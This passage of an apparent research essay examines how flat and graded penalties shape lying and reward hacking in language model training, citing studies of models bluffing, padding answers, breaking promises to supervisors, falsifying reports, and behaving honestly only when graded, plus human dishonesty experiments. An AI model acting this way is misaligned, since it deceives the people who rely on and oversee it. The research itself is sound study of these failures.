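When β is 1, leniency towards shading hardly reduces bold lies. When β is 0.1, it almost eliminates them, but the model then shades nearly every report. The smaller β is, the more the policy behaves like an offender who always takes the most rewarding option. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a policy towards a single outcome, and that the penalty for moving away from the starting model only opposes this push. According to Che and colleagues, β typically lies between 0.001 and 0.05. At those values, with rewards of a few points, the best policy would look more like the lower half of the table.

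Real training may stop far short of that policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the probability of a whole answer can be astronomically small even when every word in it is possible. Suppose a bold lie starts at a probability of one in a billion and is worth 3 points after penalties. With β = 0.1, the formula implies that the best policy would tell this lie more than 99.9% of the time, but the training run described above would have less than one chance in 10,000 of ever producing it.

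Training can also get stuck. Che and colleagues trained small models on factual questions that they could decline to answer. On questions the models could still answer correctly, the median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps. By the end of training, the push from the reward and the pull towards the starting model had both nearly disappeared, because both shrink as an answer's probability approaches zero. If a penalty schedule made honest admissions of failure that unlikely, the pull towards the starting model might not restore them.

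### Payoffs for bluffing and for honest attempts

No experiment has yet trained a model under flat and graded penalties for lies of different sizes. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) has the closest measurements. It varied what a model earned for an unsupported claim and for an honest attempt. In its programming task, the model sees a Python function and says whether it is correct. The answer "correct" always earns b points, because the reward doesn't test it. The answer "buggy" earns r points if the model also gives an input on which the function fails, and nothing otherwise. When the function is buggy, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and always earn b points, or answer honestly and earn r points with probability p, its chance of giving an input that fails.

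Most of their runs used a logic task with the same structure, in which the model outputs whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They also trained a model on school mathematics, where the safe option was "I don't know".

In a group of n answers to a buggy program, of which k bluff and the others attempt a proof, the average advantage of a bluff is

((n − k)/n)·(b − pr)

Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Honesty should therefore survive when pr/b is above 1 and bluffing should spread when it is below 1, where p is the success rate, r is the reward for a successful proof, and b is the reward for a bluff. In the easier logic task, the model started with a success rate of 0.77, so with 0.6 points for a bluff, a successful proof had to earn at least 0.78 points for honesty to survive.

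The rule held when pr/b was above 1. Across seven combinations of model and task, none of those runs ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov defined as an honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. Some runs below 1 also avoided collapse. At 0.95 on the easier logic task, all four runs became much less honest and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest. The models had become better at proofs, with success rates of 0.86 to 0.87, which raised the expected reward for an honest attempt above that for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov then replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward at the start was the same, but better proofs no longer increased it, and all four runs collapsed.

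At pr/b = 1.25, just above the threshold, one coding model became less honest before it became more honest. The share of buggy programs it called buggy fell from 66% to zero and had recovered only to 39% when training ended. About half of the programs in training were correct, so the model was also learning to say "correct" more often about those, and it started saying so about buggy programs too. Training on buggy programs alone removed the dip. After ten steps, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when training included both kinds, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy as well.

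Very large rewards for the honest verdict had a similar side effect. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements on the untrained models that "buggy" verdicts would spread to correct programs above a pr/b of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both coding models recognized correct programs about as often after training as before. At 3, they recognized only 45% and 52% of them, down from 80% and 74%, even though calling a correct program buggy never earned a reward.

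Penalties could spill over onto honest reports in the same way. A heavy deduction for inventing a perfect test score lowers the probability of the words that report one, and may do so even when an agent really did pass every test. The reward for true perfect scores would counteract this, but in the coding experiments a comparable effect wasn't always strong enough. The risk grows with the penalty for the bold lie, so a steep schedule doesn't avoid it.

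Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the collapsed models could still distinguish true statements from false ones. Before training, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish statements that follow from the rules from those that don't. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the unchanged probe still scored a true statement higher than a false one 92–99% of the time. This makes the false answers look more like lies than errors. However, the scores of false statements had also risen, so the models' internal state had shifted towards the answers they gave. At its original cutoff, the probe classed between 55% and 98% of false statements as true.

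Each task in these experiments has a single bluff worth b points, with no larger lie to switch to and no deduction for being caught, so the experiments compare rewards but not lies of different sizes. They support the assumption that differences in expected reward decide whether training makes a model more or less honest, but they can't show whether a flat penalty leaves bold lies as the ones worth telling. Adding a second, milder bluff with its own reward and penalty to the programming task would test this. The models were also small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds rest on one run at each end.

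### Lying that depends on what the grader rewards

The penalties discussed so far affect a model only through the answers they were applied to. A model that has learned facts about its own grading might also respond to rewards it has never received. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training.

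They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. Each copy then faced a coding task that required a file-editing tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

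A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one to what it read about the grader in a second task, which required falsifying a regulatory report to finish. In every document, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so a model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern.

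The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before reading any documents, so the main effect was that documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it honest. Højmark and colleagues consider such honesty brittle because it may disappear when the model has evidence that nobody is grading it.

The study didn't vary the size of a penalty or of a lie, but its result limits the earlier point about lies that a model never produces. A model that has read about a penalty schedule could avoid a bold lie without being punished for one first, as a reader of the criminal code can. It could also learn from the same text that small lies are punished lightly. It is an open question whether any current model responds to differences between penalties in this way.

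### Sanctions while the agent is in use

An operator can also punish an agent after training, for instance by withdrawing credits or access. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tried this in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. The agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Other agents could report these crimes, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction.

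Sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In the study that let agents file reports from anywhere, the sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time to the next crime was one simulated hour. Most of the other eight sanctions came so near the end of a run that the agent had little time to reoffend.

This is weak evidence that agents ignore sanctions in general. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57, and its instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict". Its written reasoning treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Crime also still brought a net gain on average. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly estimate that intimidation gained 80 points of influence and a proven report removed 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was about 69 points when a signed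 record could prove each report and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. Both are below the 80-point gain, so an offender in Becker's model would also have continued.

The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when a record could prove reports and 28 when it couldn't, which is consistent with deterrence. Their instructions also told them how likely proof was, and being told this may have been enough to cause the difference. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, *Law in Silico*, in which agents that perceived harsher punishments committed fewer crimes.

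A training penalty works differently from a sanction during use because it changes the model's weights. After many lies are caught and penalized, the model becomes less likely to produce the words of those lies in similar situations, even in later conversations that never mention a penalty. A sanction changes only the agent's circumstances and the text it reads. It can affect the next decision only if the agent notices it, connects it with what it did, and prioritizes it over its instructions. The effect may end when the text drops out of the agent's memory.

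For a graded schedule to work in training, the model has to produce both small and large lies often enough for their scores to be compared, and the algorithm has to preserve the difference between the penalties. An agent in use could read the whole schedule in a paragraph, including penalties for lies it has never told, but an agent with instructions like Anchor's might ignore it.

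## Flat and graded rewards for factual accuracy

The closest thing to a large-scale test of flat and graded schemes in language models concerns factual errors. Flat rewards give credit only to answers with no false claims, while graded rewards give credit in proportion to the share of claims that are true. This comparison is only a loose guide to lying, because most of the false claims are probably mistakes and the graded rewards don't measure how false each one is.

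### Two ways to score a long answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared the two schemes directly in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. For their binary retrieval-augmented reward, a program searches previously collected web pages for passages relevant to the answer. A second language model then compares the whole answer with these passages and gives 1 point if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. A claim that the passages neither support nor contradict does not lower the score, and "I don't know" earns the full point.

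The graded reward uses VeriScore, a method for evaluating long answers that Song, Kim and Iyyer published in 2024. A language model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against retrieved passages. The score is the share of claims that the passages support, so a claim without evidence counts the same as a contradicted one.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and neither grader makes mistakes. One false claim lowers the binary reward from 1 to 0 and the VeriScore reward from 1 to 0.9. Four more false claims leave the binary reward at 0 but lower the VeriScore reward to 0.5. Marginal deterrence therefore predicts that, under the binary reward, answers with any false claims will tend to have many.

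### Results on Qwen3

Chen and colleagues trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on factual questions from real chats. They measured the hallucination rate for long answers as the share of claims that are false, and for short answers as the share of questions the model answered wrongly when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They checked usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the general quality of answers.

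| Model and reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

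The binary reward reduced errors more in every comparison and left the quality of answers almost unchanged. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims the model removed were therefore false.

The 8B model learned to decline some short questions. After training, it answered "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about people and things of varying fame, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the instructions required an answer to every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost the facts.

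Two differences between the runs favour the binary reward. Chen and colleagues stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps because the model was getting worse at other tasks, while most other runs lasted about 2,000. The binary reward also gives credit for declining to answer, while VeriScore does not, because "I don't know" contains no supported claims. That credit may explain as much of the gap on short questions as the difference between flat and graded scoring does.

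### Why answers did not fail badly on average

Unlike a bold lie, a false claim gains the model nothing under either the flat or the graded reward. Under the flat reward, a second error doesn't lower the score of an answer that already contains one, but the model has no reason to add it. The model can also earn the full point by leaving out doubtful claims, so honesty is already its best choice and a graded penalty adds nothing.

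A model can earn more reward by making false claims when the reward also covers general quality. Chen and colleagues trained one version of the 8B model on a language model's overall rating of each answer, and its hallucination rate in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised this rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A developer who adds a flat honesty penalty to such a rating would recreate the conditions that favor large lies over small ones.

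The model's uncertainty about which of its claims are false also strengthens the binary reward's deterrent. Suppose the rest of an answer has an 80% chance of being free of errors. Adding a claim with a 50% chance of being true lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.4. If the rest of the answer has only a 10% chance of being free of errors, the same claim lowers the expected reward by 0.05. The deterrent is therefore weak only in answers that probably contain an error already. Under VeriScore, adding this claim to a ten-claim answer with an expected score of 0.8 lowers that score by less than 0.03.

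Under a flat penalty of one point for any number of false claims, an imperfect grader still deters further false claims, because each one adds to the risk of being caught, just as each theft does for Stigler's repeat thieves. If the grader catches each false claim 30% of the time, an answer with one false claim loses an expected 0.3 points, while an answer with five loses 0.83.

### How models exploited the rewards

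Suppose S of an answer's T claims have support, and the model considers adding one more claim, which has a probability q of being supported. The addition raises the expected VeriScore if

(S + q)/(T + 1) > S/T, which simplifies to q > S/T

A model that gets 60% of its claims right therefore gains by adding any claim with a better than 60% chance of being right, however trivial or irrelevant. Chen and colleagues found that the model did this by adding true information nobody asked for and by replacing details with general statements that are hard to get wrong. These changes probably explain much of the drop in its AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2.

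With the binary reward, the easiest way to improve the score is instead to write less, because an extra claim can never raise it. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak (a coefficient of 0.001), the model gave short, uninformative answers. Tripling the coefficient prevented this.

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out which feature of the binary reward mattered. One variant gave a flat one-point reward to any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5. Answer quality still suffered, so a flat reward isn't enough to protect it. Another variant scored the share of claims that the passages did not contradict, and the model again wrote true but less relevant statements.

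A third variant kept the comparison with the whole answer but replaced the single point with a rating from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles that the grader favoured. This variant came closest to testing a graded penalty for a whole answer, but its scale was poorly suited to that. The grader was to give 0–2 if it was "very confident" of an error and found several clear contradictions, and 3–4 if it was "moderately confident" and found one. No score suited a grader that was certain of a single small mistake. The scale also didn't distinguish a wrong middle name from a wrong cause of death. The variant's failure is therefore weak evidence against grading by seriousness.

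### Later comparisons

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained five models with both rewards and found almost no difference between the two rewards. The table shows the average share of supported claims on five tests of long answers.

| Model | Neither reward | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
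| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

The binary reward did better on two models and VeriScore on three. The only gap above 2 points, on Qwen3-8B, came almost entirely from one of the five tests. Neither reward reproduced the large gains that Chen and colleagues reported. For example, the share of true claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies rose from 24% to 54% in their study but fell by a point in the study by Luo and colleagues.

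The VeriScore reward in the later study also gave credit for relevance and the number of supported claims, which may have limited the padding. Luo and colleagues used both rewards as baselines for their own method, so they may have tuned the rewards less carefully. Their method trains a model to label its reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable and to leave the unreliable ones out of its answer. It raised Qwen3-8B to 70.8%, a much larger gain than either reward produced.

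In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five methods for reducing errors. These included FactGRPO, whose reward depends mainly on the share of supported claims, but not the binary reward. On a common set of tests, none of the five improved substantially on the untrained model. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, which confirms the incentive to pad. However, such claims appeared in at least 36% of the biographies from every method that produced long answers, and FactGRPO was no worse than the others. It had received only a tenth of its published training, so a longer run might have shown more padding.

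Measurement is a problem for all these comparisons. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. In the original comparison, the two rewards differed by only 3 points on Qwen3-8B's long answers.

### Flat penalties when extra content pays

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used a stricter binary reward, which gives a point only if no sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted. On Qwen3-4B, this reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 41%. It also reduced how much of the required content the answers covered, as measured by the average score on a checklist of key points, which fell from 0.46 to 0.33. Most of this drop came from biographies written without a reference text, where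 coverage collapsed under every reward they tested. On the other three tests, the average score fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

The strict reward also cut the model's win rate in creative writing from 21% to 11%, whereas Chen and colleagues found almost no loss of quality on AlpacaEval. Part of the difference may be due to the stricter rule, which penalizes claims that merely lack evidence. In early runs on a second model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones.

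The results also offer slight evidence of the failures that marginal deterrence predicts. During training, the share of fully supported answers changed much more than the share of supported claims. Suppose 80% of claims were supported both before and after training, while fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%. If all answers were equally long, the share of supported claims in the remaining answers would have fallen from about 75% to 66%. Selection could also explain this, since answers with only one or two errors are the easiest to correct, which would leave the worst answers in the remaining group.

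Wang and colleagues then combined half a point for a fully supported answer with up to half a point for covering the checklist. The penalty for unsupported sentences was still flat, but covering more of the checklist now earned reward, so after one unsupported sentence the model could attempt every other item without further penalty. On Qwen3-4B, the average number of factual sentences rose from 16 to 23, and only 26% of answers were fully supported, compared with 41% under the strict reward alone, as marginal deterrence would predict. For the second model, however, about half of the answers were fully supported under either reward, and the combined reward also raised coverage above the untrained level. No version increased the penalty with each additional unsupported sentence, so the experiment didn't test whether a graded penalty would have helped Qwen3-4B.

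Developers can also weight claims by importance. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that penalties based on the share of false claims can be gamed in long answers. It instead groups claims with the same meaning, counts each group once and gives more weight to claims that are central to the answer. This prevents a model from offsetting a false claim by repeating a true one. But weighting by centrality can underrate harmful errors, since a wrong dose mentioned in passing could matter more than a wrong definition in the opening paragraph.

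### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

For short questions, developers can score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists ten popular tests, nine of which use right-or-wrong scoring, and proposes deducting points for wrong answers.

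If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p)L

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p) for answering. This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. To set a threshold t, developers deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

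Luo and colleagues derive the same rule for single claims within a long answer. If a true claim adds u₁ to the reward and a false one subtracts u₂, the model should include any claim whose chance of being true is at least u₂/(u₁ + u₂). Neither of the two factuality rewards sets such a fixed threshold. The binary reward gives no credit for a true claim, and under VeriScore the threshold is the answer's own average, S/T.

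The threshold also depends on the grader catching every wrong answer. If the grader accepts half of the wrong answers as correct and deducts 1 point for each of the rest, the gains and losses from wrong answers cancel out on average. A guess is then worth p, and guessing always beats declining. Restoring the 50% threshold would require a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer caught.

Even with a suitable penalty, training may not teach a model to answer at the intended confidence threshold. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues retrained, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more than two-thirds sure. In their tests, every run that used the published learning rate or skipped an initial stage of supervised training ended with the model refusing to answer.

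Models can also respond to a scoring rule stated in the prompt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how many points they would get for declining. The models declined more often when the rule required more confidence, but at the 75% and 90% confidence thresholds, all four would still have scored higher by declining every question.

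### One penalty for every wrong answer

Stating the penalty in each prompt lets developers set higher stakes for some questions than for others. Within a question, however, every wrong answer still costs the same. If two possible answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being right, the difference in their expected scores is

(p₁ − p₂)(1 + L)

Under a flat reward, the model scores best by giving the answer more likely to be correct, however harmful that answer would be if wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's meaning does less damage than inventing an elevator's capacity, and that overstating the capacity is worse than a small mistake in helping a student.

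Suppose a model assigns 55% probability to an elevator's limit being 1,000 kilograms and 45% to its being 600 kilograms. A correct answer earns 1 point, and declining to answer earns 0. If any wrong answer loses 1 point, the expected score is 0.1 for answering 1,000 and −0.1 for answering 600, so a model that maximizes its expected score gives the dangerous figure. If any wrong answer loses 3 points, both expected scores are negative, so the model declines. If overstating the limit loses 5 points and understating it loses 0.2, the expected score is −1.7 for 1,000 and 0.34 for 600, so the model gives the cautious figure.

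*Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm but calls this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is weaker for questions like this one, where a grader who has the correct figure can easily tell an overestimate from an underestimate.

But the graded penalty rewards the model for dishonestly stating 600 kilograms as the limit when it thinks that figure is probably wrong. An honest answer would give both figures and recommend the lower one until someone checks, and developers would have to score that answer separately.

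## Whether leniency towards small lies leads to larger ones

A graded penalty schedule is meant to make an agent tell a small lie when it would otherwise tell a large one. This treats the two lies as substitutes. But they may be complements, if telling small lies makes an agent more likely to tell large ones, through practice or because nobody objected. The models that support leaving minor acts unpunished omit this possibility.

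Suppose a graded schedule prevents B bold lies and adds S cases of shading. Shading does h units of harm, a bold lie does H, and each case of shading leads to an average of k bold lies later. The schedule reduces total harm only if

BH > S(h + kH), which simplifies to k < B/S − h/H

In the mixed group of 100 agents, the steeper schedule replaced 30 bold lies with 100 cases of shading. If a bold lie does five times as much harm as shading, the schedule is worthwhile only while k, the share of shading cases that lead to a later bold lie, is below 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Even if shading did no harm, the limit would be only 0.3.

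Bold lies may also lead to more bold lies. This counts against the flat penalty, which leaves 30 agents telling them. If a bold lie leads to as many later bold lies as shading does, the limit on k rises from one in ten to about one in seven.

The later, larger lies may not appear where the schedule applies. For the agent in the example, reluctance takes half a point off the value of shading and 5 points off the value of the bold lie. The agent is honest under the flat penalty of 11, but it shades under the steeper schedule of 2 for shading and 11 for the bold lie, because shading is then worth half a point. If practice removed its reluctance completely, shading would be worth 1 point and the bold lie half a point, so the agent would still shade.

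The difference appears when the agent moves to a task that nobody checks. If it still had its reluctance, it would gain 1.5 points there by shading and 1 point by lying boldly, so it would shade. Without that reluctance, it would gain 6 points from the bold lie and choose that. Developers who tested the agent only under the original grader would see no change.

### People who start small

People cheat more when the rewards for cheating grow gradually, according to *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of experiments that David Welsh and colleagues published in 2015. In one experiment, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, checked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers identify false claims. One group earned $2.50 per correct answer in every round. A second earned nothing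 for two rounds and then $2.50. A third earned 25 cents, then $1, then $2.50, and cheated at about twice the rate of the other groups.

Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because the group that always earned $2.50 had just as many chances to cheat for money. However, only the payoff grew, since claiming one more correct answer than you had was the same lie at 25 cents as at $2.50. The students also faced no penalty, so the experiment can't show whether a light penalty for small cheating would have had the same effect.

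In another of Welsh's experiments, participants saw a pattern of dots and judged which side of the screen had more. Over 50 rounds, some had gradually more opportunities to profit from a wrong answer, while others had them only in the last five rounds. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, re-analysed the results for 92 participants and found that 26.1% of the gradual group ended up cheating at every opportunity, compared with 6.5% of the other group. The gradual group also had more practice at cheating, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of gradual change. It measured how often people cheated, not whether they moved on to larger lies.

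The lies themselves did grow in an experiment that Garrett and colleagues published in 2016. Participants advised a partner about how much money a jar of pennies contained. Their overstatements grew over 60 jars when overstating earned the adviser money, but not when it cost the adviser money and benefited only the partner. Brain scans of 25 participants showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less and less to self-serving lies. This fits the idea that lying feels less bad with practice, which would lower the inner cost c(s) in the earlier formula.

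Reeck and Ariely also re-analysed the data from these 25 people. When lying paid the adviser at the partner's expense, 52% ended up lying continuously, compared with 72% when it paid both of them and 8% when it cost the adviser money. The same people took part in all three conditions, so the habit mostly disappeared when lying stopped paying. That is some reassurance about lasting changes in character, but people who lose money by lying have no selfish reason to lie. Ariely co-wrote the original study, so the re-analysis isn't an independent check.

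Their measure of "continuous cheating" also doesn't require escalation, because it counts anyone who gave the better-paid answer throughout roughly the last tenth of the task, including people who had done so from the first trial. In their own experiments with the dots task, the share who met this definition ranged from 19.2% of 78 students to 52.8% of 36.

### Later experiments on escalation

Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, found no significant rise in lying over time. In their first experiment, 40 people each reported 90 private die rolls while memorizing strings of letters. Honest reports would average 3.5, but the actual reports averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so lying, if anything, declined.

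Those participants expected to be paid for every roll where they also remembered the right letter, whereas Garrett and colleagues had paid for one randomly chosen round. Reis and colleagues therefore compared the two payment methods in a second experiment with 46 people, and lying did not rise significantly under either. The task was different and participants did it online, so this was not a direct replication. There was also little lying, with reports significantly above 3.5 only when the memory task was easiest, so any escalation would have been hard to detect.

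The payment method did matter in a more recent experiment. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, had 76 students roll a virtual die 20 times and write down the first result of each round, which the students believed nobody else could see. The share who lied kept rising when one random round determined their pay, but rose and then fell when every round counted. Wu and colleagues forced their fitted curves to start at zero, which builds in some of the initial rise, but a separate analysis without those curves also showed that the trend depended on the payment method.

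Wu and colleagues think people stop escalating when they are satisfied with what they have earned, which could reconcile Garrett's result with a 2015 experiment by Effron and colleagues. As Wu and colleagues describe that experiment, participants were paid for all 20 rounds and their lying didn't escalate until the last one, when they knew it was their final chance to lie. In two further experiments that paid for every round, lying kept rising among participants who were dissatisfied with their pay but not among those who were satisfied. This limit probably doesn't apply to a model in training, because points from earlier answers don't make the next point worth less.

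Evidence from bribery suggests the opposite. Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, ran four experiments and found that people were more likely to pay a severe bribe when they could do so immediately than when they had first paid a minor one. The Association for Psychological Science describes the minor bribe as a banquet and the severe one as a vacation. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports that in the first experiment, with 86 students, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the vacation was available from the start. For example, if 20% of people had paid for the vacation after the banquet, that ratio would mean about 55% paid for it when it came first.

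That result is closer to the assumption behind marginal deterrence, since some people seem to have committed a small offence instead of a large one. But it concerns bribery rather than lying, and a banquet followed by a vacation requires two decisions to offend, while the vacation alone requires only one.

All these experiments come from a field with a poor replication record. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, collected 286 statistical tests from 99 articles and estimated that only 38% of the significant results would replicate if the studies were repeated exactly. Researchers had reported about two thirds of the tests as significant, but he estimated that only 8% of all the tests they ran, including unpublished ones, would be significant. The articles date from before 2019, and his estimates don't apply to any single study. Still, an effect that appears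 in some small experiments and not in others should carry limited weight, and none of these results gives a usable value for k.

Light penalties can also be combined with feedback about small lies. In an experiment with 79 people, Reeck and Ariely showed half of them a running total of their earnings during the dots task and the other half a running count of their "left" and "right" answers. Continuous cheating was 45.0% with the earnings display and 10.3% with the count. Nobody was fined in either group. If agents responded in the same way, a visible record of small misstatements could limit escalation without a heavier penalty, but the people in the experiment could feel uneasy about what the record showed, and agents might not.

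### Models that learn to cheat in training

For language models, the closest evidence comes from studies of whether reward hacking, or cheating on automatic checks, leads to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *School of Reward Hacks*, cited in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), reports that hacking harmless tasks has this effect. A November 2025 Anthropic paper reports the same effect from reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training developers use for models they release.

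The result for harmless tasks matters most for graded penalties. A trick that hurts nobody would count as a minor offence and receive almost no penalty under a schedule graded by harm, yet training on such tricks still had wider effects. These studies concern cheating in general and don't compare small lies with large ones or light penalties with heavy ones. They support the possibility that shading the truth leads to bold lies, but they don't measure that effect.

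Developers may be able to reduce the spillover without changing the reward. In inoculation prompting, they add to the training prompt an instruction that permits or requests the bad behaviour, and remove it when they test the model. Two papers on the method report that models trained this way behave better in testing than models trained without the instruction.

One explanation is that small offences do harm when the model understands them as wrong. If a model earns reward for a shortcut that its developers forbid, training strengthens whatever makes it willing to break rules, and that willingness can show up in other tasks. If the prompt permits the shortcut, the model can earn the same reward while following instructions. On this account, a small lie would be most damaging when developers prohibit it but training rewards it.

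The other explanation is that rewarding the behaviour does the harm, whatever the prompt calls it, and that permission only hides the result. A model that always sees the permission while it cheats may learn to cheat when something like that permission is present, and it will then look honest in tests without it. The full title of *Conditional misalignment* likewise says that common interventions "can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers". Riché and nielsrolf raise a related problem in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a post from February 2026. If behaviour becomes tied to the training prompt, almost any change of prompt could make it rarer, even one unrelated to permission.

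An experiment could separate these explanations by training three copies of a model, with identical rewards, to round up the results they report. During training, the first copy's prompt would permit rounding up, the second's would forbid it, and the third's would contain an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The researchers would then give each copy opportunities to tell bold lies, both with and without the sentence from its training prompt.

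- If the copy with permission told fewer bold lies than the other two in both tests, the meaning of the permission would matter.
- If the copies with permission and with the irrelevant sentence improved equally when their sentences disappeared, the change of prompt would be the likelier cause.
- If all three lied boldly whenever their original sentence returned, the reward would have done the damage and the permission would only have hidden it.

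Both explanations count against the steeper schedule of 2 and 11 points when developers also forbid shading, because the model then earns an average of 1 point for breaking the rule. If the label causes the harm, developers could instead permit a clearly marked approximation, such as "about 98%" for 97.6%, which isn't a lie if the reader understands that it's rounded. Permission won't help if the reward causes the harm, and developers then need to make sure that shading doesn't earn points on average.

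### Developers' rules on small lies

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It does not make honesty a hard constraint, meaning a rule Claude must always follow, but a passage quoted in *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* says that honesty should work as "something quite similar to one" and that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone".

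The wording makes no exception for small lies, so it covers a kind lie about a disliked present as well as an invented test result. Anthropic treats harm differently. Its summary, *Claude's new constitution*, pairs "high standards of honesty" with nuanced reasoning about the values at stake when avoiding harm. A model following this approach would consider how much harm an action might do, but wouldn't tell a lie on the grounds that it was small.

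The standard still depends on what counts as a lie. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* discusses Anthropic's exception for performative assertions, such as playing devil's advocate or speaking as a character. Mowshowitz, who holds himself to a similar code, also accepts false statements in games like Diplomacy, where the players have agreed to allow them. These exceptions depend on a shared understanding that the words aren't sincere, so they don't cover an agent that reports 30 passing tests instead of 12, however small the difference might seem.

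Mowshowitz notes that many good people tell white lies more freely than he does. A rule that suits one person may be too loose for a model that talks to millions, because a lie that does little harm in one conversation can do a lot when the model repeats it in every conversation. This is a reason to prohibit small lies, but it doesn't settle how severely to penalize each one.

### A strict rule with unequal penalties

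A rule that no lie is acceptable requires every lie to be worth less than the truth:

p(s)F(s) > g(s) for every lie of size s

An equal penalty means that F(s) is the same for every lie. Neither condition implies the other. The table uses the two-lie example, in which the lies gain 2 and 6 points and half of all lies are caught.

| Penalties for shading and for the bold lie | Value of shading | Value of the bold lie | Every lie worth less than the truth? | Equal penalties? |
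|---|---|---|---|---|
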